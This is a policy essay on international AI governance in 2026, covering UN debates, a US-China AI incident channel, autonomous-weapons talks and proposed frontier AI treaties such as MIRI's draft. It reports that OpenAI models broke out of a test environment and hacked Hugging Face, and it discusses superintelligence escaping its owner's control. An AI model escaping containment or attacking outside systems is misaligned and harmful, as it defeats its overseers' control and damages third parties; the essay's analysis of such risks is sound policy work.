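Trump objects to control of AI companies by anyone outside the United States, but not to government power over them as such. He told the Assembly that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely. He had earlier written on social media that his administration already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic, one of the leading developers, a supply-chain risk. A treaty that left enforcement entirely to national governments would meet part of his objection, but it would also give rivals the least assurance that others were complying.

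Earlier the same day, Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the countries leading in AI to share information about emerging safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent oversight of that framework. Aguirre notes that he used the phrase "responsible pacing", which comes closer to calling for limits on development than a secretary-general normally would.

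Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies. He complained that a handful of these companies were racing without ethical boundaries and bypassing the United Nations, including its new scientific panel on AI. Brazil used to make a similar complaint about the Budapest Convention, which it considered Western in origin, though Lula is now criticizing companies rather than a treaty.

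France supports rules for AI but also wants to develop advanced models itself. President Emmanuel Macron said countries must be able to audit AI models instead of depending on a few private actors, and called for cooperation in sensitive areas such as defence and cybersecurity. He also wanted every region to develop its own computing power and language models, and said France intended to compete at the frontier. If France succeeded, it would have more to lose from a limit on training than it does now.

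South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more concerned that the benefits of AI would be distributed unevenly. Many developing countries share that worry, which gives them a reason to distrust a treaty that would preserve the current leaders' advantage.

China argues that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. On 28 September its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China attached importance to the UN's central role and wanted a fair and reasonable system of governance (Xinhua Japanese-language service, 2026). In November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive groupings in response to an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains (China News Service, 2026). China made a similar argument when it backed a UN cybercrime treaty. However, it did not support the September declaration on human control, so its preference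 for a UN forum does not show that it would accept strict rules written there.

India, too, has backed a central role for the United Nations in AI governance, in a July 2025 statement with Brazil, Russia, China and the other BRICS members. Ten years earlier, the BRICS Ufa Declaration had called for a UN instrument on cybercrime. India itself emphasises access and development, as the Delhi summit showed.

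The United States has opposed UN work on AI even when that work imposes no duties. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI, which can only write reports. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Making a UN agreement less demanding would therefore probably not persuade this administration to join.

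The companies took a different position from the president. On 23 September France convened the Security Council to discuss AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among those who briefed it. Aguirre reports that the executives called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Earlier that month, Amodei had asked developers to improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the fears overblown.

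### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump has been more willing to deal with China bilaterally. The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as risk management. China seemed to treat them more as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had once used climate talks.

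The current round of US-China diplomacy on AI began when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

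The United States and China went further when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which say the two countries will hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and open a communication channel for AI incidents. The statements are similar, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House had said that the two sides agreed to use Trump's name for the technology.

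The channel was meant to address a recent problem. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. If something similar happened across the Pacific, the victim might mistake it for an attack by the other government. Both sides would benefit from a quick explanation even if they were racing to develop AI as fast as they could, so agreeing to the channel is no sign that either would agree to slow down.

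The Trump-Xi summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sarah Kreps, a scholar of technology policy at Cornell, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have both said AI is valuable for global competition (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

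The next exchange was due in November. On 8 October, reporters asked Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she told them to ask the responsible Chinese department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

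Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military decisions, but reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue.

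Bessent spoke first of any military decision, then of "major military actions", and finally of major military operations. The difference matters because a rule about major operations would still let a drone choose its own target in a small one. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had affirmed the narrower point that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding sounds broader, but there is no published joint text to show how much broader.

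The US and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

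The November deadline produced a conversation between two leaders and an unwritten understanding about weapons. This has some value, because in a trust dilemma each side needs a reason to expect restraint from the other, and regular contact can help provide one. But neither government has yet accepted a limit that would slow its own developers.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a further decision by a person. States have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that works by consensus and failed to ban landmines in the 1990s. In 2023 the members told a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the group could work on the contents without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

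By September 2026 the experts had adopted a report by consensus, and more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate a binding instrument, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said that the time for discussion was over. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, was more cautious, wanting rules that preserve human control while assuring states that restraint "will not undermine their legitimate security interests". Poland said it had lost that assurance under the landmine treaty.

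Several military powers disagreed with the campaign for a treaty, for different reasons. Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. China has said it supports a ban, but only on a narrowly defined class of weapons that, among several other conditions, would have to be impossible to stop once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little. India has called a binding instrument premature. In December 2023 it was one of four states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on the subject, arguing that the issue belonged in the Geneva forum.

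India's vote is somewhat at odds with its demand for universal UN treaties on cybercrime. Both positions favour the UN, but the Geneva forum works by consensus, so India can block a text there. The General Assembly can outvote India, as it did on the nuclear test ban. This suggests that India cares about its influence over the result as much as about universal membership.

In November 2026 the Geneva conference agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but it did not decide whether they will be legally binding. The United States prefers non-binding measures.

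Washington seems able to accept in a conversation with Xi that humans must be involved in military decisions, but it does not want a treaty that would let others judge whether it had followed that principle. Armed forces also have practical reasons for caution, because a weapon that must wait for a human decision may lose to one that does not, and an enemy can jam the radio link to a human operator.

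Supporters of a treaty could still write one outside the forum, as Canada did with landmines. More than 70 willing states would be enough to start. They would probably get a stronger text but lose the countries building most of the weapons. Supporters have postponed that choice and kept those countries in the talks by agreeing to draft rules in Geneva first.

### How the reasons compare with the cybercrime record

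India's best-known complaint against the Budapest Convention was that other states had written it. That complaint has much less force in AI diplomacy. The United States helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, takes part in the Geneva talks and had a vote on the UN panel, yet it resists binding rules in all three settings. China does complain about exclusive groupings, and the American supply-chain agreement gives it some grounds. But the question of who drafted the UN's rules did not keep China out of the September declaration. China more likely objected to the content, though Beijing has not said so.

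Sovereignty is still a common objection, but the United States now leads it. Russia and India feared that Western police would gain access to their data, while Trump fears that international officials would interfere in American companies. India objected to a particular clause, which the drafters of the UN cybercrime treaty could remove. Trump objects to international control of AI in general, so removing a single clause could not meet his objection.

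The largest change is the role of competition. No government refused the Budapest Convention because punishing hackers would let a rival overtake it. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September. For him, a limit would mean losing the race, a view closer to that of the opponents of the test ban and the landmine treaty than to India's position on cybercrime. China behaves in some of the same ways, with less of the rhetoric. Its companies are building their own chips and models, and it has signed nothing that would slow them.

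Some reasons for not joining AI agreements are almost the same as those given for other technology treaties. Britain complained in Paris that the text was too vague, much as India had complained that mutual legal assistance was too weak. Both governments said they wanted more than the agreement offered. Switzerland's slow legislative work resembles the domestic delays in many other treaties, and like them it is probably little evidence of whether the state is willing to join.

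Which country is the main holdout matters more than any single reason for declining. India's absence from the Budapest Convention did little harm to the convention's members, because much of the evidence they wanted was on the servers of companies in the United States, which had joined. For AI, the main holdout is the United States, which rejects international control and is home to the companies that describe themselves as closest to the dangerous capabilities. A treaty among the 22 governments that signed the September declaration could regulate the models that companies sell in their markets, much as importers apply the Cartagena Protocol at their ports. It could not cover a model that an American company trains and uses only in the United States, and the July incident happened during such use, in a test before any sale.

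The American refusal also makes it hard to tell what China would do. While Washington blocks governance under the United Nations, China can call for it without risk of having to open its data centres to inspectors, because no text will get that far. If a later American president accepted a text that required inspections, China would have to decide for the first time whether to accept it too.

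## How proposed frontier AI treaties stand up to the known reasons for refusal

Governments have not begun to negotiate a frontier AI agreement, but researchers have proposed several, and one group has written a full text. The reasons that kept states out of earlier treaties can therefore be applied to actual clauses.

### The main proposals

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably destroy humanity. The draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until somebody can build it safely, which might take decades.

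The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times that limit, so leading developers would have to return to smaller runs. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The draft would give members 120 days to put every large group of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can enter. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, because such research could let a small, easily hidden group of chips do the work of a large one. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement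 by consensus, so either country could block a decision the other wanted.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty. Developers could exceed a computing threshold if they passed audits of the model, their security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. The earlier proposals the paper reviews set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. The treaty also relies on auditors to recognise a dangerous model, but Britain's institute has said its tests cannot certify that a system is safe.

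Finke focuses on how an agreement should end. The limit on computing power would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier by giving four months' notice and citing extraordinary events.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) models its proposals on the nuclear regime. An International AI Agency would set standards and carry out inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Under a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency found compliant.

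Martin and Kelly (2026) propose the most recent model in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that governments can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that other states can verify and independent auditors can check. All the other proposals depend on this claim.

### Who writes the treaty and who can change it

The United States and China could not complain of being excluded from the drafting of MIRI's proposed agreement, because it could not exist unless both had negotiated it. Other states would have a stronger complaint than India had against the Budapest Convention. India objected that a committee on which it had no seat would decide on amendments, but an amendment to that treaty takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Under MIRI's draft, an amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree. Members outside the council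 could suggest amendments, which the council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years.

The paper defends this arrangement by arguing that AI changes quickly, and that a treaty would fall behind if a hundred governments had to agree on each new threshold. It also anticipates that other powerful states might join the council. But each new member would bring another veto, so the two founders have a reason to keep the council small.

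Past refusals suggest that states seldom stay out of a treaty because they were excluded from drafting it, so an AI treaty drafted by two states would probably lose fewer members than complaints about exclusion imply.

Scholefield and colleagues avoid a two-state council, but the founding members of their network of safety institutes, as Belfield lists them, include neither China nor India. China already objects to exclusive groupings in AI, and it would be very unlikely to let such a network pause a Chinese training run unless China had joined first.

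### Inspectors and the right to leave

MIRI's draft would reach further into ordinary commercial life than the chemical weapons inspections do. Inspectors would work continuously in commercial data centres, officials would interview AI researchers and track where they worked, and each government would have to punish banned research. In the United States, punishing research would raise a constitutional question about free speech. MIRI cites as a precedent a 1946 law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produces it, but the courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional.

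The draft protects the sovereignty of its two leading members better than that of the rest. A surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own suspected sites. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The Soviet Union and China used reservations to keep outside judges from ruling on their conduct under the Vienna Convention, and the draft would give the United States and China similar protection without a reservation. The treaty's institutions therefore could not settle an accusation by either country against the other, which is the kind most likely to end the agreement.

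Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and on Article XII. It allows a member to sabotage or bomb another state's AI facilities as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Members promise not to treat such a measured action as a provocation and not to retaliate. An American president would therefore have to ask the Senate to approve a treaty under which China could disable an American data centre and the United States would have agreed not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards, but China could veto any finding against itself.

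Article XII rests on the view that a written threat deters better than an implied one. That may be true of small states, but a great power would probably accept almost any other clause more readily.

Article XII also applies to states that never joined. A treaty cannot bind outsiders without their consent, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Governments usually understand that right as a response to an armed attack that has happened or is about to happen. Training an AI system is far from either, and a holdout would have good legal grounds to call a strike on its data centres an act of aggression.

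The proposals also differ on exit. Under MIRI's draft, a state must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment before it leaves. Finke prefers four months' notice because the fastest builders have finished a large data centre in about that time, and members should be able to respond if an outsider starts to build one. Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI.

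A notice period protects the other members only if the departing state respects it. By MIRI's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could pass the proposed ceiling in under three hours, so a state could break the limit on the same day it expelled the inspectors. This is a good reason to make departing states give up their chips. But a government unsure how dangerous AI is would see before joining that leaving would mean dismantling much of its AI industry. Finke's shorter notice period would be easier to accept, but it would also make the agreement easier to abandon.

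Great powers use treaty exit clauses. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build the defences against nuclear missiles that the treaty restricted. It has also left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice.

### Access to code, models and data centres

India refused to let foreign police obtain data without its approval, and MIRI's draft treaty would give foreign officials much more access than that. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, a member would have to show the treaty's technical body all the training code and data, and hand over copies of the model on request. The technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Both could therefore learn a French or Japanese company's methods, while France and Japan would have no equivalent right to information about American and Chinese companies.

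Some of the draft's rules would limit the damage from leaks. Inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building, and the technical body would have to log access to sensitive data. The ban on large runs would also make leaks less harmful, because the permitted runs would be small and use only approved methods, so their code would reveal little that was new.

Data centres are a harder problem, because the chips under inspection would also be running commercial and government work. At sites that matter to national security, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. The draft acknowledges that other members may find this unfair. The arrangement would also put the lightest checks where a rival would most expect to find a secret project.

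Belfield suggests inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips in the largest data centres, to see whether anyone had tampered with their monitoring devices. Even this could meet resistance. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency took more than a decade after its founding to adopt a model inspection agreement, and there would probably be less time to agree on inspections for AI.

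Better hardware could ease the problem, since a chip might report whether it was being used for a forbidden run without revealing anything else. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and MIRI researchers citing that estimate found little sign of progress more than a year after its publication. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on how well states can verify it. Until such chips exist, verification largely means letting foreign inspectors into the facilities. Drafters can reduce this intrusion but not remove it, so a government that objects to it has a real reason to refuse.

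### Leaders and latecomers

MIRI's draft sets the same ceiling for every member, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has two classes of member, but it gives the United States and China more control over the system. Only those two countries would have vetoes, and only their inspectors would approve other countries' training runs. Both would also have to agree to every sale of chipmaking equipment, even between two members. China could therefore stop ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, from selling one to South Korea.

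The equal ceiling would also preserve the American lead, because members could keep using the models they already had and American companies have the strongest ones. China would give up its chance to catch up, and Beijing might see a long freeze as the permanent second place that Salib expects it to refuse. France, which says it wants to compete at the frontier, would lose the same chance without getting a seat on the council.

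In return, the technical body would normally approve chip sales to members and refuse them to everyone else. This is a stronger inducement than anything the Budapest Convention offers, and it resembles the trade limits that helped bring states into the ozone and chemical weapons treaties. It would matter most to states that have no chip industry. It would matter less to China each year, because Chinese companies are building their own chips.

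Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would divide states more sharply, since only compliant states could buy advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that critics may call this as unfair as the nuclear treaty, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. But a state could gain access to the chips by adopting the required rules, whereas India could have joined the nuclear treaty only by disarming.

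### Strategic value

None of the proposals compensates a state for the advantage it would give up. MIRI admits that its proposed agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but argues that the lead is not worth having because superintelligence would destroy whoever built it first. That argument can persuade only governments that already fear superintelligence.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. A government that agrees would see every limit as a loss, even with better inspections.

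Finke assumes that the members of an agreement would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke thinks this fear would make them worry less about sovereignty and precedent, much as members of the nuclear treaty accepted inspections that had seemed unthinkable. This is plausible, but Finke's proposal, like MIRI's, describes what governments might sign once strategic value is no longer their main concern, and is of little use until then.

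The Council of Europe's AI convention avoided the problem by letting its parties exempt national security activities. A frontier AI agreement with the same exemption would be much easier to join, but it would not cover the projects that rivals fear most.

### Would the refusals repeat themselves?

A pessimist could predict that the states that matter will refuse a frontier AI agreement. States refused earlier technology treaties because others had written them, because the treaties threatened their sovereignty or data, because the terms were unequal, or because the technology was too valuable to limit. On this view, a frontier AI agreement would give states all of these reasons in a stronger form.

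Governments did not always act on the reasons they gave for refusing treaties. Brazil, for example, joined the Budapest Convention even though its text had not changed. Military value explained India's choices among arms treaties better than the other reasons did, so strategic value is a much better-supported basis for forecasts than the whole list of reasons.

A frontier AI agreement would strengthen some of these reasons for refusal, but which ones would depend on the state. The United States and China would have no complaint about how the treaty was drafted, but they would face the heaviest inspections and give up the most power. India has no frontier developer, so it would give up less but have more cause to complain about its status. The agreement would also offer a reason to join that earlier arms treaties did not. A superintelligent system might escape its owner's control, so a government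 that took this danger seriously would want limits on its own project as well as its rival's.

The conclusion about "the states that matter" depends on which states are necessary parties. The MIRI paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, but that if both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The agreement therefore needs only the United States and China at the start.

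A frontier AI treaty also needs the places that matter most in making AI chips. Belfield counts five: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. If these five kept advanced chips from non-members, India and Brazil could stay out without doing much harm, because they could not train a frontier model. Most of the refusals that make a universal treaty look hopeless would then matter little.

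However, more states would have to join over time. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, after five years a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which monitoring starts. Smaller groups of chips are also harder to find. The figures below are estimates from the MIRI paper.

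| Computing power, in H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easily other states could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | Probably easily |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Hard below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Harder still |

The ban on research is meant to stop this trend, but it would be among the hardest parts of the treaty to verify, because a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to make progress. Chips are spreading too. MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A refusal by India could therefore become serious by the sixth year, even if it were harmless in the first.

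An agreement that needs only the United States and China also has a drawback, because either can end it by refusing. The past behaviour of India and Brazil is weak evidence of how these two would choose. The United States and China have mixed records themselves. Both accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but neither has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

The American lead makes refusal more likely, because a leader gives up more than a follower under equal limits. Finke puts that lead at about seven months. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest for a powerful military technology is. If so, the United States should become more willing to sign as China catches up. But a close race also makes each side more afraid that the other has a secret programme, since a little cheating could decide the outcome. American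 export controls are meant to widen the gap, and if they succeed, an equal treaty will look worse to Washington.

States' reluctance to join AI treaties could fade quickly if they came to believe in the danger. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks to humanity put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' September meeting. Koh and Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that warnings from company leaders demand urgent legal work between states. Few people would have predicted this much attention a couple of years earlier.

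So far, though, attention has changed faster than policy, and neither country has accepted a limit. A treaty would require belief to grow in both capitals at about the same time, spread to two-thirds of the Senate and last through changes of government.

### Alternatives to a universal treaty

If only a few parties are necessary, governments could begin with a small group of allies rather than wait for a universal treaty. Belfield expects an International AI Agency would probably start without China, because of general hostility between the United States and China, China's anger at chip export controls and Western fear of espionage. The allies could agree on strict rules more easily, and access to chips would give others a reason to join.

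A group of this kind would reassure its members about one another and leave China free to continue. China would probably also see it as an extension of the export controls. Belfield replies that the present controls cut China off, while a Secure Chips Agreement would offer it a way to regain access. That reply is fair only if China believed the allies would let it back in.

The group would also need the United States. In principle, Taiwan and the Netherlands could refuse to supply American companies that ignored the rules. But they are unlikely to do so, because they cooperate with American controls partly as partners of the United States, and Taiwan also depends on American support against China.

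A bilateral agreement would start with the two states that matter most. An article in War on the Rocks considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, let each other monitor them, and ban any large run that did not meet both conditions. Such a deal could suit both sides if each expects the other to keep developing AI, neither thinks a small lead would bring lasting dominance, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. The article concedes that a large enough lead might be decisive, in which case the leader would rather hide its progress.

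Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two governments to trust each other. It would be easier to accept than a ceiling, because neither government would have to stop until a warning sign appeared. The difficulty would come then, because the leading state would probably see the sign first, in its own laboratories, and would have the strongest motive to deny it.

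*The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. It calls a full treaty premature because they cannot yet agree on which risks are most serious, but warns that rules limited to what both accept today could become obsolete and then be hard to replace.

The MIRI paper describes an illustrative sequence that would partly address this worry. A joint declaration comes first, followed by secure communication channels and notice of large training runs, then tested limits, and finally the full agreement. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September resembles an early step. But the early steps require little, so completing them would not show that either government was ready for the later ones.

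Bilateral deals can also avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule. Congress approved the 1972 American-Soviet interim agreement on missile launchers by a joint resolution, which needs only simple majorities. But a deal between two states ends when either leaves. It would also exclude every other country, and one of them might catch up within a couple of years, according to a MIRI estimate.

States could instead pass matching national laws. Belfield describes four duties that governments could place on developers: giving notice of large training runs, protecting models from theft, reporting large data centres and sharing safety test results. This option avoids most of the known reasons for refusal, because no foreign inspector would enter any state's territory and no state could complain about the drafting.

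Relying on national law gives up the assurance that a treaty is meant to provide. A state cannot check whether a rival is enforcing its own law, and a regulator may go easy on a company that its government wants to win. National rules are also easy to undo or block. Scholefield and colleagues cite two American examples, both with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked one, an executive order by President Biden, in January 2025, and California's governor vetoed the other.

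The leading state could also act alone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest the United States could protect itself by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries. They reason that a state that expected AI to give America overwhelming power might attack first, even if the expectation was wrong. Showing restraint would need no ratification, but it would not slow AI development or reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because it concerns only how the United States would use the technology.

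Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) say it is too soon to tell whether the most feasible approach is to stop the technology spreading, to verify limits on it, or to give one international body a monopoly. They look instead for steps that would be worth taking in all three cases. The immediate measures in MIRI's draft include several such steps, among them tracking AI chips, developing chips that can report how they are being used, and training people to verify an agreement. A government could begin all of these now, whether or not it intends to sign.
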